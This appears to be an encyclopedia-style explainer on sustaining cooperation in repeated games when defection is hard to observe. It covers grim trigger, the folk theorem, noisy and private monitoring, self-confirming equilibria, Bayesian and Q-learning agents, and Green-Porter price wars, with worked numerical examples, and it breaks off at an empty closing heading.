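# Sustaining Cooperation Among Learning Agents When Defection Cannot Be Directly Observed

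## What is defection, and what can agents see of one another?

In game theory, a repeated game models agents that face the same choice many times and can let past events affect what they do next. An agent here is any decision-maker, such as a person, firm, government or computer program. Repetition lets agents reward and punish each other. Two shops that would undercut each other if they traded for only one day may hold their prices for years if each expects a price cut to start a price war. This requires each shop to find out when the other has cut its price. Agents that see only part of what others do, or observe it with errors, may fail to punish a cheat or may punish a partner that cooperated.

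### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two agents each choose to cooperate (C) or defect (D) without knowing the other's choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) gives an everyday version. Bill and Rose each own a cap but prefer the colour of the other's, and each must decide whether to give their cap away. Suppose each values their own cap at 1 and the other's at 3. If they swap, each ends up with 3. If neither gives, each has 1. If only one gives, the giver has 0 and the other has 4. The table lists A's payoff first.

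| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A earns one more by defecting, whether B cooperates (4 instead of 3) or defects (1 instead of 0). The same is true for B. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, meaning a combination of choices from which no agent can gain by changing its own choice alone. Both agents would still prefer mutual cooperation, which earns them 3 each instead of 1.

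The stage game is a single play of this table, and the repeated game is the same table played round after round. A strategy for the repeated game is a plan that gives an action after every possible history of play. These plans grow quickly with the number of rounds. A plan for just three rounds has to cover 21 histories (the empty one, four after one round and sixteen after two), and there are more than two million ways to assign actions to them. A strategy can also prescribe a mixed action, which is a probability distribution over actions in one round, such as "cooperate with probability 0.8". The realised action is the one drawn from that distribution.

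The discount factor, δ, is the weight an agent puts on the next round relative to the present one. It lies between 0 and 1, and is close to 1 for a patient agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it makes little mathematical difference whether δ stands for impatience or for the probability that another round will follow. On the second reading, δ = 0.9 means the relationship lasts ten rounds on average. Cooperation depends on the agents not knowing which round is the last. If both know, they will defect in that round, because no punishment can follow. They then have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

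In this literature, "defection" can mean either the action D or a departure from an agreed cooperative strategy for private gain. The two usually coincide, but an agreement can permit some D's, and an agent who plays a permitted D defects only in the first sense.

### Grim trigger and the folk theorem

In early 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation had two colleagues play a game of this type a hundred times. In his comments on a draft of their report, John Nash described the strategy now known as grim trigger, in which an agent cooperates until somebody defects and then defects forever. He noted that this strategy is an equilibrium when the game has no fixed end.

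Whether the threat is strong enough depends on δ. It helps to multiply each agent's discounted total by (1−δ), which turns a stream of payoffs into a per-round average, so that earning 3 in every round is worth exactly 3. Suppose B plays grim trigger and A considers defecting now. A collects 4 in the present round, which carries weight 1−δ. From the next round on B defects, the best A can do is defect too, and A earns 1 in all the later rounds, which together carry weight δ. Cooperation is the better choice if

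3 ≥ (1−δ)·4 + δ·1.

The right-hand side equals 4 − 3δ, so the condition is δ ≥ 1/3. At δ = 0.2, defecting is worth 3.4 and the agreement fails. At δ = 0.5, defecting is worth only 2.5 and the agreement holds. Defecting later does not help A, because it faces the same comparison in every round while cooperation lasts.

The threat is also credible, because once punishment has begun both agents defect, and neither can gain by going back to C alone. Grim trigger is a subgame-perfect equilibrium here, which means that the agents' strategies remain best replies to each other after every history, including histories nobody expected to reach.

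The threshold depends on the payoffs. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, does the same calculation with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and gets 1/2. He concludes that an experimenter who finds defection at δ = 0.4 and cooperation at δ = 0.6 in that game has measured the threshold and learned little about the algorithm under test. The threshold also depends on how long the punishment lasts. With the payoffs in the table, a defector gains 1 now and loses 2 in each round of mutual defection that follows. Cooperation needs δ ≥ 1/2 if the punishment lasts one round, and a δ of at least about 0.37 if it lasts two. Permanent punishment requires the least patience, and as long as everyone sees everything, its severity does no harm because nobody ever has to carry it out.

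Threats can support other outcomes besides cooperation in every round. The general result is called the folk theorem. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) shows that sufficiently patient agents can sustain, as a subgame-perfect equilibrium, any feasible payoffs that give each agent more than its punishment payoff, which is the lowest payoff the others can hold it to. In the prisoner's dilemma the punishment payoff is 1, because an agent can always secure that much by defecting. With more than two agents, the theorem needs an extra condition that makes it possible to reward those who carried out a punishment.

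The theorem also covers unequal bargains. Suppose B always cooperates and the agreement allows A to play D in one round out of five. A then averages 3.2 and B averages 2.4. Both averages are above 1, so patient agents can sustain this agreement. Defection in every round can also be an equilibrium, so Garrido-Merchán thinks that readers learn almost nothing about how well agents cooperate from the statement "the agents reached an equilibrium".

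All of this, including the inequality for grim trigger, assumes that agents notice defection at once and never mistake cooperation for it. The payoff of 4 has weight 1−δ because the defector receives it for only one round before the other agent notices. If noticing takes n rounds, the defector earns 4 in each of them and the condition becomes δⁿ ≥ 1/3. This requires δ to be at least 0.80 for a delay of five rounds and about 0.90 for ten. The 3 on the left-hand side is the payoff to an agent that cooperates and is never punished by mistake. Once agents punish on noisy signals, both sides of the inequality change.

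### What can stay hidden

Agents can fail to observe one another in several ways, which call for different remedies. In the simplest case, an action is hidden. *Private Observation, Communication and Collusion* (Kandori and Matsushima, 1998) uses secret price cutting as its leading example. A firm cannot see the discounts its rivals offer and can only judge from its own sales. If those sales are poor, a rival may have cheated, or customers may have bought less that month.

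Even an agent that sees every action may not know the probabilities with which the actions were chosen. In the bargain where A may play D one time in five, the agents could put A's D's on a schedule, say every fifth round, and B would spot any extra one immediately. If A instead draws at random and in private, B learns very little from a single D, because an agent with a 20% chance of defecting and one with a 60% chance can both produce it. Scheduling is often simpler, but some tasks need unpredictability. For example, if two agents share the job of inspecting a supplier and publish the dates of their visits, the supplier can prepare for them.

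Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues (2026) build *Test-then-Punish* around this problem. Under their version of grim trigger, agents must punish as soon as anyone departs from the agreed mixed action, but an agent that sees only realised actions cannot do this. The exception is when the agreement gives an action probability zero, because a single appearance of that action then proves a departure. This is why "always cooperate" is so easy to police when actions are visible.

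Older theory often assumed this difficulty away. Fudenberg and Maskin point out that earlier work on repeated games assumed that agents could observe past mixed actions whenever these were used as punishments. They drop this assumption and show that the folk theorem still holds when agents are rewarded for punishing as they should. They also mention that, in practice, agents can make their mixing observable by letting everyone inspect the outcome of the randomising device afterwards.

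Third, an agent may not see what another agent plans to do in situations that have not arisen. If A and B have both cooperated for a thousand rounds, B cannot tell whether A is playing grim trigger or would keep cooperating even if B defected, because the two strategies differ only after a defection and none has occurred. Observing A's actions more clearly would not help B tell them apart.

### Perfect, public and private monitoring

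Economists classify repeated games by what the agents observe after each round. *Repeated Games and Reputations*, the standard textbook by Mailath and Samuelson, divides the subject into perfect, imperfect public, and private monitoring.

Under perfect monitoring, every agent sees exactly what the others did. Two petrol stations that face each other across a road and display their prices on large boards come close to this, as do two programs that record every action in a shared log neither can alter. Capitaine and colleagues use the term more strictly, only for games in which agents also see the probabilities with which the others choose their actions. They class a game with visible actions and hidden probabilities as one of imperfect monitoring. This difference explains an apparent conflict in the literature. Garrido-Merchán writes that agents detect a deviation with certainty under perfect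 monitoring, although his definition requires only that they see actions. His claim is true of an agreement to take particular actions, but for an agreement to randomise it holds only under the stricter definition. The two programs could meet that definition by publishing the seeds of their random-number generators after each round.

Under imperfect public monitoring, all agents see the same signal, which is only statistically related to what they did. Two farmers who share a well can both read its water level. A low level may mean that one of them took too much or that it has not rained. Similarly, programs that share a server may all see the same measure of its response time, which rises when one of them sends too many requests or when outside traffic surges.

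A common signal lets agents coordinate punishment, though they may still punish an innocent party. *Designing Efficient Resource Sharing For Impatient Players Using Limited Monitoring* (2013) distinguishes the public history, which is the sequence of signals everyone has seen, from an agent's private history, which also includes its own past actions and payoffs. If all agents base their behaviour on the public history alone, each knows when the others will start and stop punishing.

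Under private monitoring, each agent receives its own signal and does not know what the others saw. Secret price cuts are the classic example, and Kandori (2001), in *Introduction to Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*, adds trade in goods of uncertain quality, where only the buyer learns the quality. A software example is a network of computers that relay one another's messages, each logging only its immediate neighbours. *A Folk Theorem for Indefinitely Repeated Network Games* (Benso, 2025) studies agents who likewise see only their neighbours' moves. According to Kandori, private monitoring is complex to analyse because agents lack common information, and theorists knew little about it until shortly before he wrote.

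### Agents that learn

The agents described so far each choose a strategy and keep to it. A learning agent changes its strategy in response to the outcomes it observes. Many experiments on this subject use Q-learning, a simple method from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error, guided by rewards.

A Q-learning agent keeps a table of values. In the version that Meylahn and Schäfer (2026), in *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, study, the agent remembers only the last round, which had one of four outcomes (CC, CD, DC or DD, with its own action first). The table holds a number for each outcome paired with each possible next action, eight in all. Each number, written Q(s,a), estimates the long-run average payoff from taking action a after outcome s. After every round the agent adjusts the entry it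 has just used:

new Q(s,a) = (1−α)·old Q(s,a) + α·[(1−δ)·payoff + δ·(best Q-value after the new outcome)].

The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far one experience moves the estimate. Suppose α = 0.1 and δ = 0.9, and after mutual cooperation the agent tries D, whose entry is currently 2. The other agent cooperates, so the payoff is 4. If the best entry for the resulting outcome is only 1.5, because the other agent has tended to retaliate there, the estimate falls to 1.975 despite the high payoff. If that best entry is 3.5, because the other agent has tended not to retaliate, the estimate rises to about 2.16. A learner can therefore be deterred by a punishment without being told about it.

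Most of the time the agent takes the action with the higher value, but it also has to try the alternative now and then or its estimates go stale. The usual rule goes by the name ε-greedy. As *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) defines it, the agent takes a highest-valued action with probability 1−ε and otherwise picks any action at random. With two actions, half of the random picks land on the preferred one anyway, so the agent does something it did not prefer with probability ε/2. (Conventions vary: Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, let ε stand for the whole chance of the unpreferred action.)

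Exploration produces unintended defections. With ε = 0.1, an agent whose table favours cooperation still plays D in 5% of rounds. When two such agents meet, at least one plays D in nearly 10% of rounds, so a pair that strictly followed grim trigger would fall into permanent punishment after about ten rounds on average. An exploratory D is not defection in the wider sense, since the agent did not depart from cooperation for gain, but the partner cannot tell it from a D that was played for gain.

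A learner's strategy also changes over time. It consists of the action the learner currently prefers after each of the four outcomes, so there are 16 possible strategies. When two entries are nearly equal, a small change in them can switch the learner from one strategy to another, and the switch is invisible from outside until the relevant outcome occurs again. Researchers often let exploration fade to zero in simulations so that behaviour eventually settles. Meylahn and Schäfer argue that algorithms in real use will probably have to keep exploring in order to adapt. In their model, exploration and learning continue at a constant rate, and two Q-learners keep moving among strategy pairs without settling. Meylahn and Schäfer therefore measure cooperation by the share of time a pair spends in cooperative strategies. These changes in strategy make a partner hard to judge even when every action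 is visible. A long record is normally better evidence than a short one, but a learner's long record mixes its present strategy with others it has already dropped.

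## What do publicly observed actions leave hidden?

### Hidden probabilities

Suppose two monitoring programs, A and B, share a data link that can carry one report at a time. In each round, each program either sends or yields. A program that sends alone earns 3, and a program that yields earns 0. If both send, the reports collide and each program loses 1. A timetable would prevent collisions, but an intruder who learned it would know when each program was silent. The programs therefore agree to each yield at random in half the rounds. If both comply, each averages 0.5 per round. But B secretly yields in only 30% of rounds, which raises its average to 0.7 and lowers A's to 0.1.

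A has a complete log of who sent and who yielded, but it cannot point to a round in which B broke the agreement, because the agreement allows both actions in every round. Each action is only weak evidence. An honest partner yields with probability 0.5 and a cheat with probability 0.3. If A starts with a 10% belief that B is a cheat, seeing B send once raises that to about 13%, and seeing B yield once instead lowers it to about 6%. Even ten rounds don't reliably distinguish the two, since an honest partner yields three times or fewer with probability 17%, and a cheat yields five times or more with probability 15%.

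A longer record helps if B's probability of yielding stays the same. Over a thousand rounds, an honest partner will almost always yield between 450 and 550 times, and B will yield about 300 times. A still has to decide how large a shortfall justifies punishment, which is a statistical testing problem. Capitaine and colleagues compare it to anti-doping enforcement, where officials cannot see athletes take drugs. Officials instead track each athlete's biological markers over time and impose sanctions once the series becomes sufficiently unlikely for a clean athlete.

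No log of sends and yields, however long, can prove defection, because an honest partner could produce any such sequence with some probability. Only an action the agreement never permits would be conclusive, such as B deliberately cutting off one of A's reports halfway through.

### Plans that never come into play

A longer record does not reveal what an agent would do in situations that have not arisen. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, an unbroken run of cooperation is consistent with grim trigger, unconditional cooperation, and tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous action. When any two of these three strategies meet, both agents cooperate in every round.

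A must defect to find out which of these strategies B is using. Suppose the payoffs are those in the earlier table and δ is 0.9. A defects once, goes back to cooperating, and watches what B does. If B never retaliates, A exploits it from then on. If B never forgives, A defects too. The last column gives A's total discounted gain or loss compared with never testing B.

| B's strategy | B's next three actions | Effect on A |
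|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | C, C, C | +9.1 |
| Tit-for-tat | D, C, C | −1.7 |
| Grim trigger | D, D, D | −18.7 |

If A considers the three strategies equally likely, the test costs it 3.8 points on average, and A does better to remain ignorant.

B's motives are equally hard to see. B may be cooperating only because it expects A to retaliate, and might defect in every round if it knew A would tolerate it. An unconditional cooperator can therefore have a history without defections with a partner that would exploit it.

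Such mistakes can persist in a self-confirming equilibrium, which Fudenberg and Levine (1993) define in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium*. Each agent plays a best reply to its beliefs about the others, and those beliefs are correct about everything that happens on the path of play, but they may be wrong about what would happen after a deviation. Suppose A and B both cooperate whatever the other does, and each believes that the other plays grim trigger. Cooperating is a best reply to that belief, and nothing either agent sees will ever contradict it. This is not a Nash equilibrium, because neither agent would actually punish a defection, so either could defect and earn 4 in every round.

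From outside, these agents look exactly like two that really play grim trigger, which is a Nash equilibrium. With two agents, a theorist can always construct a Nash equilibrium with the same outcome by replacing each agent's untested plans with the plans its partner expects. With more agents this can fail, because two of them may hold different beliefs about a third. Fudenberg and Levine stated conditions under which every self-confirming equilibrium would still have the outcome of a Nash equilibrium, but *Strongly Consistent Self‐Confirming Equilibrium* (Kamada, 2010) gives a counterexample to their theorem.

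False beliefs can also keep agents from cooperating. Suppose agents A and B each defect in the first round and then copy the other's previous move, but each believes the other will always defect. Both keep defecting and earn 1 point per round. If A cooperated once, it would lose 1 point in that round, but B would cooperate in the next, and the two could earn 3 points each per round from then on. Neither tries this because each expects the other to defect anyway.

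If A wrongly believes that B will tolerate defection, A defects and soon learns otherwise, but if A wrongly believes that B will punish defection, A cooperates and gets no evidence that it is wrong. Fudenberg and Levine (2008) draw this contrast for economic policy in *Self Confirming Equilibrium and Lucas Critique*. A government that adopts a new policy because of a false belief sees results that contradict the belief, whereas agents in a bad self-confirming equilibrium generate no such evidence. They can escape only if they experiment enough with actions they would not otherwise take. A Q-learner that keeps exploring experiments in this way automatically.

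In 1999, Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine developed a stricter version of self-confirming equilibrium, in which agents use what they know about one another's payoffs when they form beliefs about untested behaviour. This rules out some beliefs but leaves many others possible in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. After A defects, B does best to forgive if it expects A to cooperate again only when forgiven, and to retaliate if it expects A to go on defecting. B's payoffs are the same in both cases, so A cannot work out from them alone how B would respond.

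### Can rational learners predict each other?

A learning rule is a strategy, since it determines what the agent does after every history. To predict a learner, an agent must predict how the learner will react to what it sees, including the agent's own actions. According to Garrido-Merchán, a learner can treat its partner as a fixed part of the environment exactly when the partner's behaviour is stationary, and this fails when the partner is also learning.

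*Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993) gives a condition under which learners come to predict each other. Each agent starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the strategies its partner might be using. It updates this prior by Bayes' rule after every round and always plays a best reply to its current beliefs. If each prior gives positive probability to the partner's actual strategy (a "grain of truth"), the agents' forecasts become accurate and play comes to resemble a Nash equilibrium.

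For example, suppose A is sure that B will answer any defection with permanent defection, but suspects that B may also start defecting unprovoked in some round. A gives probability 45% to round one, 22.5% to round two, and half as much to each later round as to the one before, which leaves 10% for "never". After ten rounds of cooperation, the probability of "never" has risen to 99%. B has the same beliefs about A. The best reply to such beliefs is a plan of the same type, to cooperate up to some round or forever and to answer defection with defection. Each prior therefore gives positive probability to the other player's actual plan, which means it contains a "grain of truth".

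A has learned here how play will continue if both agents carry on as planned, but not whether B would retaliate. A was certain about that from the start, and no event has tested its belief. Kalai and Lehrer's result therefore does not solve the problem of untested plans.

Critics have focused on how much the agents must agree on before play begins. Kalai and Lehrer's theorem also holds under a somewhat weaker condition, absolute continuity, which requires that no agent rules out an event that can happen. Miller and Sanchirico (1996) gave another proof of the result to clarify what this assumption does, and concluded that it casts doubt on the result's relevance. Sandroni and Werlang (1995), in *A comment on 'Rational learning lead to nash equilibrium'*, consider the assumption harmless when the game has a fixed number of rounds. In an infinite game it is much stronger, because it also covers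 events that nobody could observe in finite time, such as "B yields in exactly 30% of rounds in the long run".

The condition is sufficient for learning but not necessary. If B yields with a constant probability of 0.3 and A spreads its belief evenly over all probabilities between 0 and 1, A gives probability zero to exactly 0.3, but its forecasts still approach 0.3. If B is also learning, however, B changes its behaviour in response to A, so A's belief that B's yielding probability is constant is false.

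A broader prior cannot fully solve this problem, because no prior covers every strategy. For any forecasting rule, there is a strategy that sends whenever the rule gives "send" a probability of one half or less, and yields otherwise. Against this strategy, the forecast is wrong by at least one half in every round. An agent therefore has to limit its attention to some set of strategies, and the question is whether a reasonable set exists.

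Nachbar (1997) argued in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* that in many games no set of strategies meets three conditions. Agents must be able to learn to predict any strategies in the set, the set must contain a best reply for each agent, and it must be neutral, so that the theorist does not build the desired outcome into it. A neutral set does not depend on the payoffs and treats the agents alike. If it contains a strategy, it also contains trivial variants, such as the same strategy with the actions swapped, and if it contains a randomising strategy, it also contains a deterministic counterpart.

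Nachbar's example is matching pennies, in which two agents each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. Suppose the set of strategies is "always heads", "always tails" and "randomise 50:50". An agent that believes each of these possible should watch its opponent and exploit what it learns, for instance by playing heads if it wants to match and the opponent keeps playing heads. None of the three strategies does this, so the best reply lies outside the set. Adding more complicated strategies gives the agent more to learn, which makes its best reply more complicated again. In Nachbar's proof, every deterministic strategy in a neutral set has a variant that makes it choose the wrong action in every round. An agent that could learn to predict this variant would not stick to the original strategy.

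The theorem applies only to games in which no action is weakly dominant, meaning at least as good as every alternative whatever the partner does. It therefore does not cover the prisoner's dilemma, the standard model of cooperation, because D is dominant in a single round. It does cover the shared link, where sending is better if the partner yields and worse if the partner sends, but only if the agents are sufficiently impatient. In matching pennies and some other games, it holds for any degree of patience. Nachbar says that failure is possible but does not claim that it is likely. Nachbar (2005) later extended the argument to a large class of repeated games in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*.

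Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, replies that Nachbar demands too much. Agents need to predict only the play that results when everyone optimises, whereas Nachbar's variants often lower their own payoffs. In a game where both agents gain by choosing the same action, an opponent that always mismatches forgoes its own payoff too, so a rational agent need not prepare for it. Norman proves that agents in such coordination games can learn to play an approximate equilibrium even if they start with a uniform prior over all strategies with limited memory. They must know the memory limit, because otherwise a strategy that has looked familiar for a long time could still do something new. His reply works less well for games like matching pennies, where every equilibrium requires randomising.

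Foster and Young's *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (2001) studies such games. It allows any priors and learning rules, as long as agents base their forecasts only on observed actions. It also assumes that each agent is uncertain about the other's exact payoffs. In its version of matching pennies, the prizes are things like ice cream and crisps, and neither agent knows exactly how much the other likes them.

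A rational agent that cares only about the present round randomises only if its two actions have exactly the same expected payoff. If B predicts that A will play heads with probability 0.127, then B's payoffs from the four outcomes must satisfy an exact equation for B to randomise. If those payoffs were drawn at random from a continuous range, the chance of this is zero. B therefore plays heads or tails for certain, and so does A. But if both could predict this, the one due to lose would switch, so at least one of them must be predicting badly. Foster and Young extend the proof to agents with any discount factor below one. For almost all payoffs close to those of the original game, some agent never learns to predict the other, and play does not settle near a Nash equilibrium.

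Observers who only count actions may not notice that an agent is following a predictable pattern. In fictitious play, each agent responds to the past frequencies of its opponent's actions. When two agents play standard matching pennies this way, their overall action frequencies approach 50:50 even though neither agent randomises. Similarly, a program on the shared link could pass a simple count by yielding in half the rounds, yet follow a pattern that the intruder could learn.

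Foster and Young's main theorem does not cover the prisoner's dilemma, because it requires a zero-sum game in which every equilibrium mixes all actions. They add that if normally distributed errors disturb the payoffs of any finite game, failure has a positive probability, because the errors can occasionally turn the game into a very different one. In a prisoner's dilemma, this is very unlikely if the errors are small compared with the payoffs.

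Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, construct a set that contains every computable strategy as well as the best replies to beliefs about that set. They use a reflective oracle, a theoretical device that programs can consult about the behaviour of other programs, including programs that consult the same oracle. The oracle avoids contradictions by randomising some of its answers. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, a 2016 thesis with an earlier version of the construction, explains that it avoids the impossibility results because the set does not meet Nachbar's requirement of deterministic counterparts, and because the oracle can make two actions in matching pennies exactly equal in value, which Foster and Young's argument rules out.

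This solves the mathematical problem, but all the agents must know the same oracle, so they share something important before play begins. The strategies are also only limit-computable: a computer can produce ever better approximations, but with no way to determine how close they are. Other proposals require less of the agents. *Fixed Points in Mortal Population Games*, a post on the Alignment Forum, suggests infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning in which an agent can work with partial models of others. In another approach, agents keep a simple hypothesis about their partner until they reject it based on the data.

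### Inferring intentions from recorded play

Experimenters can ask people for their whole plan, but agents in a game usually cannot ask this of each other. In the strategy method, participants state what they would do for each possible choice by the others, including choices that might never come up in play. Researchers have often used this method with public goods games, in which group members decide how much money to put into a common pot that the experimenter increases and divides equally. Hausladen, Engel and Schubert (2026), in *Identifying Latent Intentions via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite a meta-analysis of such studies in which 61.3% of participants were conditional cooperators, who give more when others do, and 19.2% were free riders, who give nothing. An agent can get similar information about a program if the program's owner discloses the code.

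Researchers who have only the record of play must fit a model to it. Earlier attempts to sort participants into types this way left 18.5% to 32% of them in groups with names like "confused" or "other". Hausladen and colleagues tried to explain this remainder with data on 50,390 decisions by 2,938 people. They first grouped participants whose contributions followed a similar course over time, even if the rises and falls came in different rounds. They then applied inverse Q-learning, which infers from a person's choices the rewards that would lead a Q-learner to make them. Their version lets each person switch between a cooperative and a defecting intention, and it identified 21.4% of participants as "Switchers", who do so often. Because a Switcher's defections are often brief, Hausladen and colleagues recommend patience before breaking off cooperation.

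That advice depends on the pattern of behaviour, which is directly visible in the data. The intentions are more speculative, because the model assumes that people have hidden intentions to cooperate or defect and finds the sequence of intentions that best explains their choices. Someone who was confused or testing the others' reactions could have made similar choices.

Behaviour in one setting may also be a poor guide to behaviour in another. Hausladen and colleagues list results from a 2021 study by Fallucci that classified 58% of participants as reciprocators and 9% as self-interested "gamesmen" when groups stayed together. When participants changed groups at random, the figures were 25% and 52%. Perhaps many people in the stable groups reciprocated only because they would meet the same partners again. If so, an observer could not have used their records in those groups to tell them apart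 from people who would have cooperated anyway.

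## How can agents punish when a bad outcome may be nobody's fault?

Agents that share only a noisy signal have to punish after an outcome that defection makes more likely, and that outcome will sometimes occur even when everyone has cooperated.

### Price wars without cheating

Edward Green and Robert Porter studied this problem in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (1984). In their model, each firm chooses how much to produce without seeing what the others produce. All firms see the market price, which falls when total output rises but also moves with random changes in demand. In the strategy, as described in *Repeated Games II* (Levin, 2006), the firms hold back output as long as the price stays above a threshold. If it falls below, they all switch for a fixed number of rounds to the larger quantities they would choose in a one-off game, and then hold back output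 again.

Suppose two firms can each ship 3 or 4 truckloads. The price per load averages 13 minus the total shipped, and each load costs 1 to produce. If both ship 3, the average price is 7 and each earns 18 on average. If one ships 4 while the other ships 3, the first earns 20 and the second earns 15. If both ship 4, each earns 16. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and in a price war both firms ship 4.

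Demand shocks move the price by a normally distributed amount with a standard deviation of 1. With the threshold at 5, the price triggers a war in 2.3% of rounds if both firms hold back, and in 16% if one of them cheats. With the threshold at 6, these figures are 16% and 50%. A lower threshold causes fewer wars but makes cheating safer, so each war has to last longer. Very patient firms need wars of nine rounds with the threshold at 5, and of six rounds with the threshold at 6. They spend about a sixth of their time at war in the first case and nearly half in the second, and earn about 17.7 and 17.0 per round. (Choosing such a threshold is a problem in statistical testing.)

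No firm ever cheats in this equilibrium, and both firms can work this out, so when the price collapses they know that weak demand caused it. They still start a price war, because each expects the other to ship 4 and its best reply is to ship 4 too. If they forgave every price drop they knew was not caused by cheating, they would forgive all of them, and a firm could cheat without risking a price war. The model assumes that the firms do not then agree to call off the war, although both would gain if they did.

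### What a false alarm costs

The loss from false punishment is easier to calculate in the earlier prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. The agents now see only a shared signal, which is good with probability 0.9 if both cooperate and 0.5 if one defects.

If a cooperator always received either 3 or 0, it could infer its partner's action from its payoff. *Lectures 5—6* (Wolitzky, 2024) avoids this in a game of the same form by treating the numbers in the table as averages. The payoff an agent receives depends only on its own action and the signal. Here, a cooperator could gain 3.75 after a good signal and lose 3.75 after a bad one, which averages 3 with a cooperating partner and 0 with a defecting one.

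Suppose both agents play grim trigger and defect forever after the first bad signal. The value v of this arrangement, as an average per round, satisfies

v = (1−δ)·3 + δ·(0.9·v + 0.1·1).

At δ = 0.95, v is about 1.69. Cooperation lasts ten rounds on average, then ends permanently. The threat deters defection, which would yield only 1.48, but it is far harsher than necessary.

To find the mildest punishment that works, it helps to express it as a fine F, measured in points of the current round. A defector gains 1 now and raises the probability of a bad signal from 0.1 to 0.5. The fine deters it if 0.4·F ≥ 1, so F must be at least 2.5. Cooperators also face this fine with probability 0.1, which costs them 0.25 per round and leaves 2.75. If p is the probability of a good signal when both cooperate, and q is the probability when one defects, the best payoff is

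3 − (1−p)·(4−3)/(p−q).

This is the highest payoff the agents can sustain with strongly symmetric strategies, under which both take the same action after every history. The discount factor does not appear in the formula. More patient agents give more weight to future losses, so they can use a shorter or less likely punishment, but it must still amount to a loss of 2.5 points.

Wolitzky's "tolerant grim trigger" reaches this maximum. After a bad signal, a public random draw determines whether both agents keep cooperating or defect forever. The table compares this strategy with ordinary grim trigger.

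| δ | Payoff from grim trigger | Chance that a bad signal ends cooperation under the tolerant version | Payoff from the tolerant version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.59 | 2.75 | 99% | 2.75 |
| 0.80 | 2.43 | 36% | 2.75 |
| 0.95 | 1.69 | 7.5% | 2.75 |
| 0.99 | 1.18 | 1.4% | 2.75 |

Cooperation fails when δ is below about 0.59, because even permanent punishment is then worth less than 2.5 points. Without noise, a δ of 1/3 was enough to sustain cooperation. Above 0.59, ordinary grim trigger does worse as agents become more patient, because the rounds before the first false alarm count for less.

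The agents can also punish for a fixed time, as Green and Porter's firms do, instead of using a random draw. At δ = 0.95, one round of mutual defection is too short to deter defection, but two rounds are enough, and the agents then earn 2.69. Two rounds are also enough at any other δ above about 0.8, so the agents do not need to know each other's patience exactly.

Better signals raise the maximum payoff. If mutual cooperation produced a bad signal only 1% of the time, the agents could earn up to 2.98. But if defection lowered the probability of a good signal only from 0.9 to 0.8, they could earn at most 2. If the probability fell only to 0.85, they could do no better than mutual defection.

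Less symmetric or more complicated strategies might beat 2.75. For partnership games with two public signals, *Private Strategy and Efficiency* constructs an equilibrium in which agents also take their own past actions into account and get higher payoffs than in the best symmetric equilibrium based on public signals alone. Using past actions can help only if the agents randomise, because Wolitzky shows that any equilibrium without randomisation has an equivalent that uses only the public signals.

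### Future payoffs as rewards and fines

Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti (1990), in *Toward a Theory of Discounted Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, developed a general method for such problems. It centres on the continuation value, the average payoff an agent can expect from the next round onwards. Levin compares continuation values to the bonuses and penalties an employer promises a worker. The agents have no employer and no court to enforce a contract, so each promised value must be a payoff they can sustain in equilibrium.

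Let w(y) be the continuation value after signal y, u(a) the payoff from the agreed actions a, and π(y|a) the probability of y when the agents take those actions. The agents can sustain a payoff v if

v = (1−δ)·u(a) + δ·Σ π(y|a)·w(y),

and if no agent can increase its own total by changing its action. A set of payoffs is self-generating if the agents can produce every payoff in it this way, using only continuation values from the same set. Every payoff in a bounded self-generating set is an equilibrium payoff. The set must be bounded because the agents could otherwise justify any payoff today by promising a larger one tomorrow, and a still larger one the day after.

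In the example, the set of payoffs {1, 2.75} is self-generating when δ is 10/17, or about 0.59. The agents get a payoff of 1 by defecting and promising 1 again after either signal. They get 2.75 by cooperating and promising 2.75 after a good signal and 1 after a bad one, since (7/17)·3 + (10/17)·(0.9·2.75 + 0.1·1) = 2.75. An agent that defected instead would get (7/17)·4 + (10/17)·(0.5·2.75 + 0.5·1), which is also 2.75, so it would gain nothing. With these two checks, there is no need to examine every possible history.

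The method also gives an algorithm for computing equilibrium payoffs. A computer starts with the set of all feasible payoffs, removes those that the agents cannot support using continuation values still in the set, and repeats. The set shrinks towards the set of equilibrium payoffs. Abreu and colleagues also found that the agents need only the extreme continuation values, a "bang-bang" property that simplifies the search. The tolerant grim trigger uses this property, because its continuation values are always either the best or the worst symmetric payoff.

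Punishment can last until the next good signal, rather than forever or for a fixed time. Levin analyses a rule of this kind, under which agents cooperate after a good signal and defect after a bad one. Suppose the signal is good with probability 0.2 when both defect. With the payoffs used here, the rule is then an equilibrium for δ between about 0.67 and 0.77, and at δ = 0.7 it gives a payoff of 2.73. More patient agents would break the rule by cooperating during the punishment. An agent that does this loses 1 point but raises the chance of a good signal, which would end the punishment, from 0.2 to 0.5.

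### When both partners are under suspicion

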